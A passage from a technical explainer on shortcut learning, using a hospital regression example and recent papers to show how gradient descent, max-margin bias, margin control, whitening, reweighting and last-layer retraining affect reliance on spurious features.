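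Part of the reason is how training finds the weights. Large models are too complex for a direct solution like the normal equations, so practitioners use **gradient descent**. It starts with weights at or near zero and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. A shortcut feature can gain weight during training even if its best weight is zero. Whether it later loses that weight depends on the loss function and the data.

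### A shortcut that gains weight and loses it again

The nurse's triage score, s = x + h, which gets no weight under least squares, shows this with squared loss. With unlimited records, each weight changes at a rate equal to the covariance between its input and the model's current error:

- rate of change of a = 1 − a − b
- rate of change of b = 1 − a − 1.25b

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. The loss is half the squared error, and the halving doesn't change which weights minimize it.

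At the start, the error is y itself. Both inputs have a covariance of 1 with y, so both weights rise at the same rate.

| Time | Weight on x | Weight on s | Training risk | Zero | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.67 | 1.83 | 2.00 |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.58 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
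| 30 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score's weight, b, peaks at about 0.40 at time 1.4, when the error's covariance with the score reaches zero. The error's covariance with the blood measurement is still 0.10, so that measurement's weight, a, keeps rising. The rise in a makes the error's covariance with the score negative, and b starts to fall.

At the peak, the training risk is within 5% of its minimum. An analyst who ended training there because the training risk was barely falling would have a model with an excess risk of 0.25 if the score went blank and 0.84 if it reversed.

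The slow decline comes from the two directions in which the inputs vary. Their variances, 2.13 where the inputs rise together and 0.12 where one rises as the other falls, are the **eigenvalues** of the inputs' covariance matrix. Gradient descent closes the gap to the final weights separately in each direction, at a rate equal to the eigenvalue, so the gap halves every 0.3 units of time in the first direction and every 5.9 in the second. The score's weight is the difference between the two decays:

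b = 0.496 × (e^(−0.117t) − e^(−2.13t)).

The model therefore learns early that recovery rises with both inputs, and learns only much later which of the two matters. Stopping early acts much like a ridge penalty, since it also favours the high-variance direction. At time t, the weight in each direction has reached a fraction 1 − e^(−variance × t) of its least-squares value.

If the eigenvalues were equal, the score would never get any weight, because gradient descent would move the two weights straight towards their final values of 1 and 0. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) recommends equalising the eigenvalues before fitting. Whitening does this by replacing the inputs with uncorrelated combinations that each have variance 1, and it doesn't require knowing which input is the shortcut. It would not help with the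 doctor's note, because the least-squares solution itself gives the note weight.

Changing the optimizer can also change the order of learning. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with a spectral version on two-layer linear networks with squared loss. Ordinary gradient descent from a small initialization learns the components of the solution one at a time, largest first, while the spectral version learns them all at the same speed. The paper cites a suggestion that faster learning can increase reliance on spurious features, and does not present equal speed as a way to prevent that reliance.

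### Margins and the max-margin classifier

Squared loss has a minimum that gradient descent eventually reaches, but logistic loss may not have one. With labels of 1 and −1, a classifier's **margin** on an example is the label times the model's output, so it is positive when the answer is right. The logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero. If some set of weights classifies every training example correctly, doubling those weights lowers the loss, so gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit.

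The direction of the weights does converge to that of the **max-margin classifier**, which has the smallest sum of squared weights among classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1. This resembles the minimum-norm solution in regression, except that the constraint is a margin of at least 1 instead of an exact fit. Holstege and colleagues show that the max-margin classifier also favours directions with large eigenvalues, because a small weight on a high-variance input is enough to produce a large margin.

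Nagarajan and colleagues asked whether classifiers trained this way would still use a shortcut when the task gave them no need to. They defined an easy task by five rules:

- The core features determine the label exactly.
- The core features have the same distribution in training and in use.
- Among examples with the same label, the shortcut is independent of the core features.
- The shortcut takes only two values in training.
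- The core features and the shortcut are separate inputs.

Breaking any one of these rules introduces a different reason for failure. For example, if the inputs are x and x + s, the second input mixes x and s and may predict the label perfectly in training, and the max-margin classifier uses it.

The simplest easy task has x = y, with s equal to y in a share p of the examples and to −y in the rest. Margins of at least 1 require w_x + w_s ≥ 1 and w_x − w_s ≥ 1, where w_x and w_s are the two weights. Any weight on the shortcut, positive or negative, forces w_x above 1, so the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weight norm that meets these constraints, has w_x = 1 and w_s = 0 however often the shortcut agrees with the label. The researchers identify two features of real datasets that break this result.

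### Geometric skew

In the four-point task, every example is equally easy to classify from the core feature, but real examples vary in difficulty. With both handwritten digits and small photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that giving more examples a margin of 1 required larger core weights. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more of the rare, hard examples.

The shortcut divides the training data into a majority, where it agrees with the label, and a minority, where it disagrees. Because the minority is small, modest core weights are enough to classify it. The max-margin classifier can therefore use the shortcut for the majority and keep its core weights small.

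Suppose the shortcut s is 1 or −1, the hardest majority example has a core value 0.2 from zero, and the hardest minority example has a core value 1 from zero. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 5 to give every example a margin of at least 1, and the square of that weight is 25. The max-margin classifier instead has weights of 1.67 on the core feature and 0.67 on the shortcut, and their squares add up to 3.2. The hardest majority example gets a margin of 0.2 × 1.67 + 0.67 = 1, and the hardest minority example gets 1.67 − 0.67 = 1. If the shortcut later reverses, this classifier mislabels every example with a core value less than 0.4 from zero, although the core feature alone would classify them all correctly.

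Theorem 1 in the paper gives bounds for any easy task. Let r be the length of the core-only weights that the minority requires, divided by the length that the whole dataset requires. With shortcut values of 1 and −1, the shortcut's weight satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1.

This short form omits a term that is small when the whole dataset requires large core weights. In the example, r is 1/5, so the bounds are about 0.1 and 4, a wide range around the true value of 0.67. The bounds are more informative at the extremes. As the minority disappears, r approaches 0 and the lower bound approaches 1, where reversing the shortcut can turn a margin of 1 into −1. When the minority is as hard to classify as the whole dataset, r is 1 and the shortcut gets no weight.

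The researchers also tested a linear classifier that predicted whether people had a higher or lower level of obesity from their height, weight and habits. Trained on the original data, the max-margin classifier made no test errors and gave almost no weight to whether a person used public transport. They then selected a training set in which public transport use agreed with the label for 581 people and disagreed for 10. The classifier trained on this set was 99.5% accurate on test cases where the two agreed and 57.2% accurate where they disagreed.

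A dataset can have this problem without a visible correlation. In another experiment, the researchers tinted pictures of cats and dogs blue or green independently of the label, with only about 20 green pictures among 18,000. A neural network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points when all the test pictures were green. Their explanation is that subtracting the green channel from the blue one leaves a copy of the picture whose sign depends on the tint. This copy shows the animal correctly in nearly all the training pictures and as a negative in the green ones, so it works as a shortcut.

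### Statistical skew

Gradient descent can also rely on a shortcut that the max-margin classifier ignores, because it approaches that classifier so slowly. For the four-point task, Nagarajan and colleagues solved the path exactly. They used the exponential loss, e^(−margin), which behaves like logistic loss when margins are large. Starting from zero,

- w_x + w_s = ln(1 + 2pt)
- w_x − w_s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

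The shortcut's weight rises towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) and never comes back down. Its share of the output falls only because the core weight keeps growing, roughly as ln t. When the shortcut agrees with the label in 90% of examples, the weights are:

| Time | Weight on x | Weight on s | Ratio of s to x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 2.02 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 4.12 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
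| 1,000 | 6.40 | 1.10 | 0.17 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.30 | 1.10 | 0.08 |

The ratio would reach 0.01 only at about time 10⁴⁸. Under squared loss, the triage score's weight had fallen to 0.01 by time 30.

The shortcut gains its weight in the first steps, when all examples have the same loss and so contribute equally to the gradient. In these steps, the gradient for the shortcut's weight is 2p − 1 = 0.8 times the gradient for the core feature's weight. By the time the model could rely on the core feature instead, it classifies every example correctly with a growing margin, and the gradients are close to zero.

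A shortcut feature with a larger scale gets a larger gradient. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for a network with one part for each feature. The shortcut's part learns faster at first if the shortcut's strength, multiplied by 2p − 1, exceeds the core feature's strength, where p is the majority group's share of the training data. With a 90% majority, the shortcut has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature.

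In the four-point task, the core weight is always larger than the shortcut weight, so the classifier makes no errors as long as s is 1 or −1. At time 1,000, a reversed shortcut would have to be almost 6 times its training size to change a prediction. The remaining shortcut weight does more harm when some examples have core values close to zero.

Theorem 2 extends the result to any easy task whose core features have the same distribution in the majority and the minority, a condition that rules out geometric skew. The shortcut's share of the output then shrinks only as fast as 1/ln t, times a factor that grows with p and is zero when p is one half.

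In neural networks, both skews usually occur together, so the researchers built datasets that separated them. They made two copies of each of 30,000 digit images, one with an agreeing shortcut and one with a disagreeing shortcut. This control set of 60,000 has neither skew. They then duplicated the agreeing examples until these outnumbered the others ten to one, for a total of 330,000. Repeating an example does not change the max-margin classifier, so the larger set has only the statistical skew. Networks trained on it were less accurate than the control networks when the shortcut changed. The same was true of a ten-class version with small photographs, but there the control network was not completely robust either, which suggests that neural networks have other reasons to fail.

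The paper suggests weight decay as a remedy because it greatly speeds up convergence to the max-margin direction. But a penalty of fixed size permanently leaves some weight on the shortcut. In Li's classification example, which also had a perfect core feature and 90% agreement, the penalized shortcut weight stayed at about half the core weight. The solution gets close to the max-margin direction only if the penalty is very small.

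### Fitting the exceptions with noise

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don’t blame Dataset Shift!*, added irrelevant inputs to the four-point task and found a much worse failure. One input equals the label. Another, the shortcut, is 10 or −10 and agrees in sign with the label 90% of the time in training. The other 298 inputs are Gaussian noise. They trained logistic regression on 1,000 examples and tested it on data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

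The model classified all the training examples correctly, but its test accuracy was under 40%, even after 50,000 passes through the training set. Its training loss was around 10⁻⁹, so the optimizer had not got stuck. Test accuracy was about 90% where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% where it disagreed. The model had used the shortcut for most of the training data and the noise in the exceptions to memorise them.

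A simpler case with only 5 exceptions shows why the max-margin classifier prefers this:

1. The core feature alone requires a weight of 1, with a square of 1.
2. A weight of 0.3 on the shortcut gives a margin of 3 to the 995 examples where it agrees and −3 to the 5 exceptions. Its square is only 0.09.
3. Each exception has 298 noise values, whose squares add up to about 298. Raising its margin by 4, from −3 to 1, adds about 16/298 to the sum of squared weights, or 0.27 for all five.
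4. These noise weights change the margins of the other examples at random, with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a margin of 3 almost never falls below 1.

The squared weights sum to 0.36, compared with 1 for the core feature alone. The max-margin classifier can't have a larger sum, so its core weight is at most 0.6, even though the core feature alone is enough to classify every example correctly.

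Theorem 1 in the paper states that, with high probability, the shortcut contributes more to the max-margin classifier's output than the core feature does. The exceptions must make up at most a tenth of the examples, and the number of inputs and the scale of the shortcut must be large enough. Accuracy on new exceptions is then no better than guessing. The theorem also covers models with fewer weights than examples, so surplus weights aren't necessary for the failure. However, it states only that suitable constants exist, without giving their values. The experiment has 100 exceptions among 1,000 examples and 300 inputs, which satisfies the theorem's condition only if one of those constants is below about 0.37, so the theorem may not cover it.

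Puli and colleagues point out that this result is stronger than that of Nagarajan and colleagues, who prove that the shortcut gets a positive weight. A classifier can give the shortcut some weight and still make no errors, as Li's did.

### Losses that favour uniform margins

The max-margin classifier allows margins to be unequal as long as none is below 1. Puli and colleagues prove that requiring equal margins on all training examples removes the problem in their task. With fewer input dimensions than examples, the only linear classifier with equal margins uses the core feature alone. Least squares would find this classifier, because fitting labels of 1 and −1 exactly gives every example a margin of 1.

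The researchers designed loss functions that reward a larger margin only up to a point, which they call margin control. Two of them add a penalty to the logistic loss, based on either the square of the output or the logarithm of 1 plus that square. A third reverses the reward once the margin passes a threshold. The fourth shrinks the output before it enters the logistic loss, and shrinks it more as the margin grows. That loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.28 times an adjustable constant, T. (The paper gives 0.278T, which is the value of the shrunken output at that margin.)

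They tested these losses on three standard datasets. In CelebA, the label is blond hair and the shortcut is gender. In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird and the shortcut is the background. In CivilComments, the label is whether a comment is toxic and the shortcut is a mention of a demographic group. The table gives the accuracy in the worst group, where a group is one combination of label and shortcut values.

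| Training loss | Shortcut labels for choosing settings | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Yes | 72.8% | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| Margin control (four losses) | Yes | 79.4–82.8% | 75.9–80.5% | 67.8–69.9% |
| Logistic | No | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| Margin control (four losses) | No | 70.3–76.7% | 74.5–78.7% | 65.6–67.8% |

Each figure averages only two runs, and the results for logistic loss on CelebA varied a lot between them. But all four losses did better on all three datasets, in both settings. Tuning may provide part of the benefit without a new loss. On CelebA, changing only the learning rate and weight decay moved the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points. The researchers' explanation is that large values of both keep the margins from growing.

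Whitening leads to a similar preference. Holstege and colleagues show that the max-margin classifier on whitened data has the smallest average squared margin among those with every margin at least 1, so its margins are equal whenever that is possible. They tested this on a version of Puli and colleagues' task with a little noise in the core feature and the shortcut. Logistic regression relied on the shortcut without whitening, but whitening made its accuracy nearly perfect as long as there were fewer noise inputs than examples.

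When there are more noise inputs than examples, they prove what the whitened classifier's weights approach as both numbers grow. With a noise variance of 0.01 and 90% agreement, the core feature contributes about 0.97 to the output and the shortcut about 0.02, exactly as in least squares with unlimited data. Whitening is less reliable when the number of noise inputs is close to the number of examples, because it then amplifies directions in which the data hardly vary.

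### Shortcuts as leading directions in linear networks

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) argues that the max-margin preference is not the only cause. The paper studies linear networks, which stack several layers with no nonlinear functions between them, trained with squared loss. To analyze the speed of learning, it assumes that the layers are infinitely wide, in which case the network learns each direction at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, as in the triage example. The inputs form Gaussian clusters, and most examples belong to clusters where the shortcut agrees with the label.

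By Proposition 3.1, if the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the eigenvalue for a cluster's direction is V + πm², where V is the average variance within clusters, π is the cluster's share of the data, and m is the distance of its centre from zero. The directions of large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner.

Proposition 3.2 gives the size of each direction's weight after training as πm/(V + πm²). Suppose m is 1 and V is 0.25. A cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.64, and one with 5% gets 0.17. If V is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83, and with no variance both are 1. The imbalance that remains after training therefore depends on the variance within clusters.

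Lim and colleagues also consider margin control with a strong penalty on squared outputs. The penalty keeps outputs close to zero, where the logistic loss is almost linear. A linear loss plus a squared penalty has its minimum where a squared error would, so the network learns the same decision boundary as under squared loss. They conclude in Corollary 3.3 that the network can still rely on the shortcut even though its margins are small.

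This is compatible with Puli and colleagues' result. In their task, the core feature equals the label exactly, and squared loss gives the shortcut no weight. In Lim and colleagues' setting, variance within clusters acts as measurement noise, so the shortcut carries information that the noisy core features lack, as with the imprecise blood test. Their second cause seems to be mostly this information. Margin control should therefore help when a classifier ignores a sufficient core feature, but less when the core feature is noisy.

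The paper also reports that, on both Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut labels aligned more closely than the true labels with the leading directions of a ResNet-18, a standard image network. The researchers chose the shortcut labels by looking at the network's predictions, so it isn't surprising that the two matched. The alignment is better evidence than the match because it doesn't follow from that choice.

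### A network that learns the shortcut first

A linear model cannot build new features, whereas a neural network has to learn its core features during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a case where this matters. Each input is 1 or −1, and the label is 1 when the first two inputs differ and −1 when they match (the XOR rule). Neither of these two inputs predicts the label on its own. The third input is a shortcut that agrees with the label except in a share λ of the examples, and the remaining inputs are noise.

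The model is a two-layer network with a standard curved function (the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero). It trains on logistic loss with a fresh batch of examples at each step. The proof follows three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, each unit's shortcut weight takes the same sign as the unit's output weight.
2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially and come to dominate the output. The XOR weights also grow, but from a much smaller initial push.
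3. The majority examples now have large margins and contribute little gradient. The shortcut grows more slowly, and the growth of the XOR weights almost stops.

Theorem 3.2 covers training that lasts about as long as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. The core features determine the label perfectly here, so the network relies on the shortcut only because it is easier to learn.

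The theorem requires λ to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. For constant λ, the evidence comes from simulations and a simplified model of one unit. In the simulations, a network with a large enough minority later learned XOR, but it kept the shortcut and used different units for the two features.

In the simplified model, the time until the XOR weight overtakes the shortcut weight is

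log(√g / w₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)g), with g = log((1 − λ)/λ),

where w₀ is the initial XOR weight. If w₀ is 0.01, the time is about 13 for a 10% minority, 59 for a 1% minority and 400 for a 0.1% minority. A network trained for a fixed time could therefore learn the right rule with one dataset and miss it with another that has fewer exceptions.

Batch size may also matter. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, conclude that gradient descent on the full dataset favours the shortcut, while small random batches favour the core feature. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller batches reduced reliance on colour, and adding noise to the images increased it. This doesn't contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar, whose proof requires batches so large that their randomness hardly affects training. Li and colleagues assume that the network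 has already formed separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut early in training, and they model the competition between those parts as a game instead of deriving it from the gradients. Their experiments therefore support using small batches better than their theorems do.

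## Recovering the right weights when the shortcut is known

Whitening, weight decay and margin control use no information about which input is the shortcut, and they would not fix the hospital's model. Someone who knows that the note is the shortcut has better options, each of which changes the training data and therefore the normal equations 1 = a + b and 2 = a + 2.25b.

### Deleting, blurring or hiding the note

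Deleting the note's column removes the lower equation and the b in the upper one, which leaves a = 1. This is the core-only predictor, and the hospital only has to know which column to delete. (With fewer examples than weights, as Khani and Liang showed, deletion can raise the error.)

Another option is to keep the column and add random noise of variance v to it during training. The noise is unrelated to x and y, so it changes only the variance of s. The lower equation becomes 2 = a + (2.25 + v)b, which gives b = 1/(1.25 + v) and a = 1 − b. On average the noise adds vb² to the training risk, so it acts as a ridge penalty on b alone. An ordinary ridge penalty would also shrink a, but here a rises towards 1 as b falls.

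The weights are exactly right only when the noise is infinite. Huang, Halbe and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* for a regression almost identical to the hospital's, in which s equals y in training and is zero in use. They train on both the original records and altered copies. Adding a noisy copy of each record to the hospital's data would halve the effect of the noise, giving b = 1/(1.25 + v/2).

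To fix this, Huang and colleagues add a penalty whenever the model's loss differs between a record and its copy. As the penalty grows, the weight on s goes to zero even if the noise is small. A simpler version for the hospital penalises the squared difference between the two predictions, multiplied by a constant λ, which gives b = 1/(1.25 + v/2 + λv). With v = 1 and λ = 100, b is about 0.01. Huang and colleagues compare losses instead of predictions because some alterations change the right answer. For example, removing a zebra from a photograph changes the answer to "how many zebras are there?"

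A third option is to hide the note, by setting s to 0 in a random fraction p of the records. This multiplies the variance of s and its covariances with x and y by 1 − p. The equations become:

- 1 = a + (1 − p)b
- 2 = a + 2.25b

So b = 1/(1.25 + p) and a = 1 − (1 − p)b. The table gives the excess test risk for several versions of each remedy. The rows with reversed notes are for reweighting, which comes next.

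| Training data | Weight on x | Weight on s | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 2.08 | 4.96 |
| Noise of variance 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 1.93 |
| Noise of variance 10 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Note hidden in 10% | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 1.68 | 4.15 |
| Note hidden in 50% | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 2.29 |
| Note hidden in 90% | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 1.46 |
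| Note reversed in 10% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 2.10 |
| Note reversed in 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Note deleted | 1 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Hiding the note prepares the model for little other than blank notes. Even when the note is hidden in 90% of records, s keeps a weight of 0.47, because the note still predicts the target very well in the remaining records and adds no error in the blank ones.

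A few blank records barely help because the model uses the same weight on x for both kinds of record. With 10% blank, raising that weight from 0.33 to 1 would reduce the squared error on each blank record by 0.44. If b stayed the same, it would also raise the squared error on each completed record by 0.54, because the predictions would rise much too steeply with x. There are nine completed records for every blank one, so the total error would increase.

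The hospital could remove the conflict by giving blank records their own weight on x, using an added column that equals x when the note is blank and 0 otherwise. With unlimited data, the fit would then be 0.2x + 0.8s for completed records and x for blank ones, however rare the blanks were. This works only because blank records can be identified, so it would not help with notes attached to the wrong patients.

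### Reweighting records where the shortcut fails

Suppose the table also contains some records from the second hospital, whose doctors score how ill the patient is. In those records s = −y + h. The analyst can give them extra weight in the average loss. Let r be the weighted share of normal records minus that of reversed ones. The variance of s is 2.25 in both groups, but its covariances partly cancel, to r with x and 2r with y:

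- 1 = a + rb
- 2r = ra + 2.25b

The solution is b = r/(2.25 − r²) and a = 1 − rb. With only normal records, r is 1 and the weights are again 0.2 on x and 0.8 on s. If 5% of the records are reversed, r is 0.9 and the weights are 0.44 on x and 0.63 on s. Counting each reversed record 19 times makes the shares of normal and reversed records equal, so r is 0, b is 0 and a is 1. If each counts more than 19 times, b turns negative and the model relies on the reversed note.

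*NeuronTune* (2025) gives a simpler formula for this path, which for the hospital would be b = 0.8r. It comes from minimising a lower bound on the loss that leaves out the variance of x, so it is correct only at r = 0 and r = 1. At r = 0.5 it gives 0.4, but the true value is 0.25.

Equal shares are right here because the two groups have equally strong correlations of opposite sign. If the second hospital's doctors used only half the range, so that s = −0.5y + h, the reversed records would need two thirds of the total weight to cancel the others. With equal shares, the note would keep a regression weight of 0.17.

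Reweighting requires knowing which records are reversed, and it reduces precision. If a share q of n records is reversed and the normal and reversed groups have equal total weight, the sampling variance of the weight on x is about 1/(4nq(1 − q)). For 1,000 records with 50 reversed, the estimate is as precise as one from 190 equally weighted records. Discarding normal records until 50 of each kind remained would leave 100. A hospital that could delete the shortcut column instead would keep all 1,000.

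### Fitting on clean records alone

If the hospital has m records without notes, it can fit the model to those alone. By Mourtada's formula, with one weight and a noise variance of 1, the expected excess risk is then 1/(m − 2). This is 1 with three records and 0.5 with four, which is already lower than the 0.64 from fitting unlimited contaminated records when the note is blank.

That comparison is between averages, but a weight fitted to only four records varies a lot. In about 18% of four-record samples, the fitted weight would be further from 1 than the contaminated model's weight of 0.2. With ten records, this happens about 3% of the time, and the expected excess is 0.125.

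The difference between pooling and separating is largest when clean records are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 records have blank notes. Fitting one pair of weights to all the records gives an excess error of about 0.62 on new patients with blank notes, whereas fitting only those 100 gives about 0.01. The pooled fit does worse, even though it includes the same 100 records, because the note predicts the target in the other 99%.

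### Shortcuts that are not a separate column

In this table, deleting the shortcut works at least as well as any of the other remedies. The others matter when the shortcut is harder to isolate, such as the background of an animal photograph, which occupies the same grid of pixels as the animal.

With photographs, one can do something similar to adding noise by pasting the animal onto other backgrounds. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) shows that the choice of backgrounds matters. Images from different wildlife cameras differ in incidental details, such as the number of trees in view, but also in habitat, which helps to identify a species. Randomising the whole background would remove the information about habitat along with the incidental details.

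Their linear model has unlimited pictures from each of D cameras. The target depends on features of the animal and on habitat features, and the incidental features are irrelevant across all possible cameras. But with few cameras, incidental details happen to line up with habitat, and more pictures from the same cameras don't change that. Let K be the reduction in error available from using the habitat features correctly, and k the total number of features that vary by camera. The excess risk on new cameras is then:

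- at least K(1 − D/k) with no alteration, when D is less than k
- exactly K, whatever the number of cameras, when training randomises both habitat and incidental features
- at most a quantity that shrinks roughly as (log D)/D when training randomises only the incidental features

In their simulations k is 505, so with 50 cameras the unaltered model forgoes at least 90% of K.

The researchers then tested this on real pictures from 243 training cameras, pasting each animal only onto backgrounds from cameras that had also recorded its species. On new cameras, this raised a score that counts all species equally from 30.2 to 36.5, while pasting onto backgrounds from any camera raised it to 34.7. The difference between the two methods was larger for recorded bird calls, where mixing recordings within a region raised the score from 27.8 to 37.8 and mixing across all regions raised it to 33.7. So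 indiscriminate randomisation still improved the scores, contrary to what the simple theory might suggest, but by less.

### Refitting the last layer of a network

Altering pictures requires someone to cut out the animals, and retraining a large network takes a lot of compute. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found a method that takes less labor and compute. The last layer of a classifier is a linear model whose inputs are features that the earlier layers compute. They keep those features, discard the last layer's weights, and fit new ones on a small set of examples in which the shortcut is equally common with every label. Fitting the last layer is then the hospital's problem with r = 0.

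The method assumes that the network has learned the core feature, and the researchers tested this assumption on Waterbirds. In the usual training set, 95% of birds have a matching background. A network trained on it classified 73.8% of the worst group correctly, but 93.7% when a plain grey background replaced the scenery. A network that saw no mismatched birds in this training improved from 38.4% to 94% with the same change. Both networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helped them recognise birds, but the researchers report similar results on other data without pretraining.

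They then refitted the last layer on balanced examples from the validation set. Besides the three datasets in the margin-control experiments, they used MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its shortcut is words such as "no" and "never", which are more common in contradictions.

| Dataset | Worst group, original | Worst group, refitted | Average, original | Average, refitted |
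|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages use the training mix of groups, where the shortcut is informative, so we would expect some loss there, as in the hospital example. The gain in the worst group is about as large as that from Group DRO, which trains the whole network with extra weight on whichever group is doing worst. Group DRO needs group labels for every training example, while refitting needs them only for the validation set.

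Refitting cannot supply a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues also used pictures that stack a simple digit, the shortcut, on top of a harder image. When the digit matched the label in every training picture, the networks were always wrong on pictures where the two didn't match. Refitting recovered high accuracy if the harder image was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. When the digit didn't match the label in 1% of the training pictures, refitting came close to the best possible accuracy for cars and trucks too.

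Refitting only the last layer can also fall well short of full training. ImageNet classifiers tend to rely on texture when texture and shape conflict, and a standard one classified only 21.4% of such images by shape. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

### When the learned features mix the two inputs

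*Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2023) explains one way refitting can fail, using nearly the same data as the hospital example. The model is a two-layer linear network. The first layer forms features as weighted sums of the inputs, and the second combines the features into a prediction. Training on contaminated data gives the same overall weights as least squares, which are 0.2 and 0.8 for the hospital. When the model is used, s is pure noise with the same variance as h, and the analyst refits only the second layer.

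The simplest network has one feature, which after training is 0.2x + 0.8s, up to a scale factor. Refitting can only multiply it by a constant c. When s is just the noise h, the error is (1 − 0.2c)x + e − 0.8ch, and the risk is

(1 − 0.2c)² + 1 + 0.16c².

The minimum is at c = 1, where the risk is 1.8. Refitting on unlimited clean data therefore changes nothing, because increasing c to recover more of x also amplifies the noise from s. If s were exactly zero in use, c = 5 would give the core-only predictor. A network that kept x and s as separate features would also refit perfectly.

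The damage depends on how the noise in the target compares with the noise in the shortcut. For the one-feature network, the excess after refitting is C²/(C² + S), where C is Var(e) and S is Var(h). With S at 0.25:

| Var(e) | Weight on x in training | Excess risk after refitting | Excess as a share of Var(e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.038 | 38% |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.0004 | 4% |

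Theorem 1 in the paper covers larger networks when C is less than S. After long training and refitting, the test error is at most (1 + C/S) times the lowest possible error. Theorem 2 covers the opposite case, which includes the hospital, where C is four times S. In this case, the test error stays above the minimum by a proportion that is the product of two terms. One grows with C/S, and the other depends on the learned features and is at most 1.

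Ye and colleagues tested the theory by flipping labels at random to make the core feature noisier. They compared refitting on features from a network pretrained only on ImageNet with refitting on its features after further training. On Waterbirds with correct labels, the further training raised worst-group accuracy after refitting by 1.8 percentage points. With 10% of labels flipped, it lowered that accuracy by 5.5 points. It already lowered accuracy with 6% flipped, just above the 5% of pictures in which the background is misleading. On CelebA, the benefit fell from 2.5 points to 0.5 but remained positive.

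Their remedy is to extract some features from the ImageNet network without using the labels, freeze them, and train the rest as usual. In the hospital, this would mean keeping a separate copy of x. With 10% of labels flipped, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds after refitting was 92.4%, compared with 87.6% for ordinary training. Using only the frozen features did slightly better, at 93.1%, so much of the benefit on this dataset may come from leaving the ImageNet features unchanged. With correct labels, using only the frozen features did worse than ordinary training, at 93.2% compared with 95.0%.

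### Balance in the refitting data

Some earlier work reported that refitting helped even when the held-out examples had the same imbalance as the training set. The hospital example gives no reason to expect this, since refitting with the same r leads to the same b. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that refitting on unseen examples brings the last layer closer to a less biased max-margin classifier. But the refitted layer had not reached that classifier even after ten times the usual number of steps, and the smallest margin in a group was a poor predictor of accuracy on that group.

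They then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for training and refitting, with the amount of data held constant. Refitting gave significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the training data, and made results worse when its data were less balanced. Worst-group accuracy after refitting closely tracked that of a whole network trained at the same balance, with correlations above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. On MultiNLI, accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size, so equal group sizes are not always the best target there either.

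Hill and colleagues attribute the earlier gains to hidden differences in how balanced the data were. For Waterbirds, the held-out examples came from a validation set with more birds on mismatched backgrounds than the training set. Another method gives more weight to examples that the original network misclassifies, which are disproportionately exceptions to the shortcut.

How much extra weight the exceptions need depends on the amount of data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analyse refitting with squared loss when one class is rare. With unlimited examples, the two classes have equal error rates if the weight on the rare class is R, the ratio of common to rare examples. With limited examples the weight has to be

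R + (R − 1)δ/(2π − δ),

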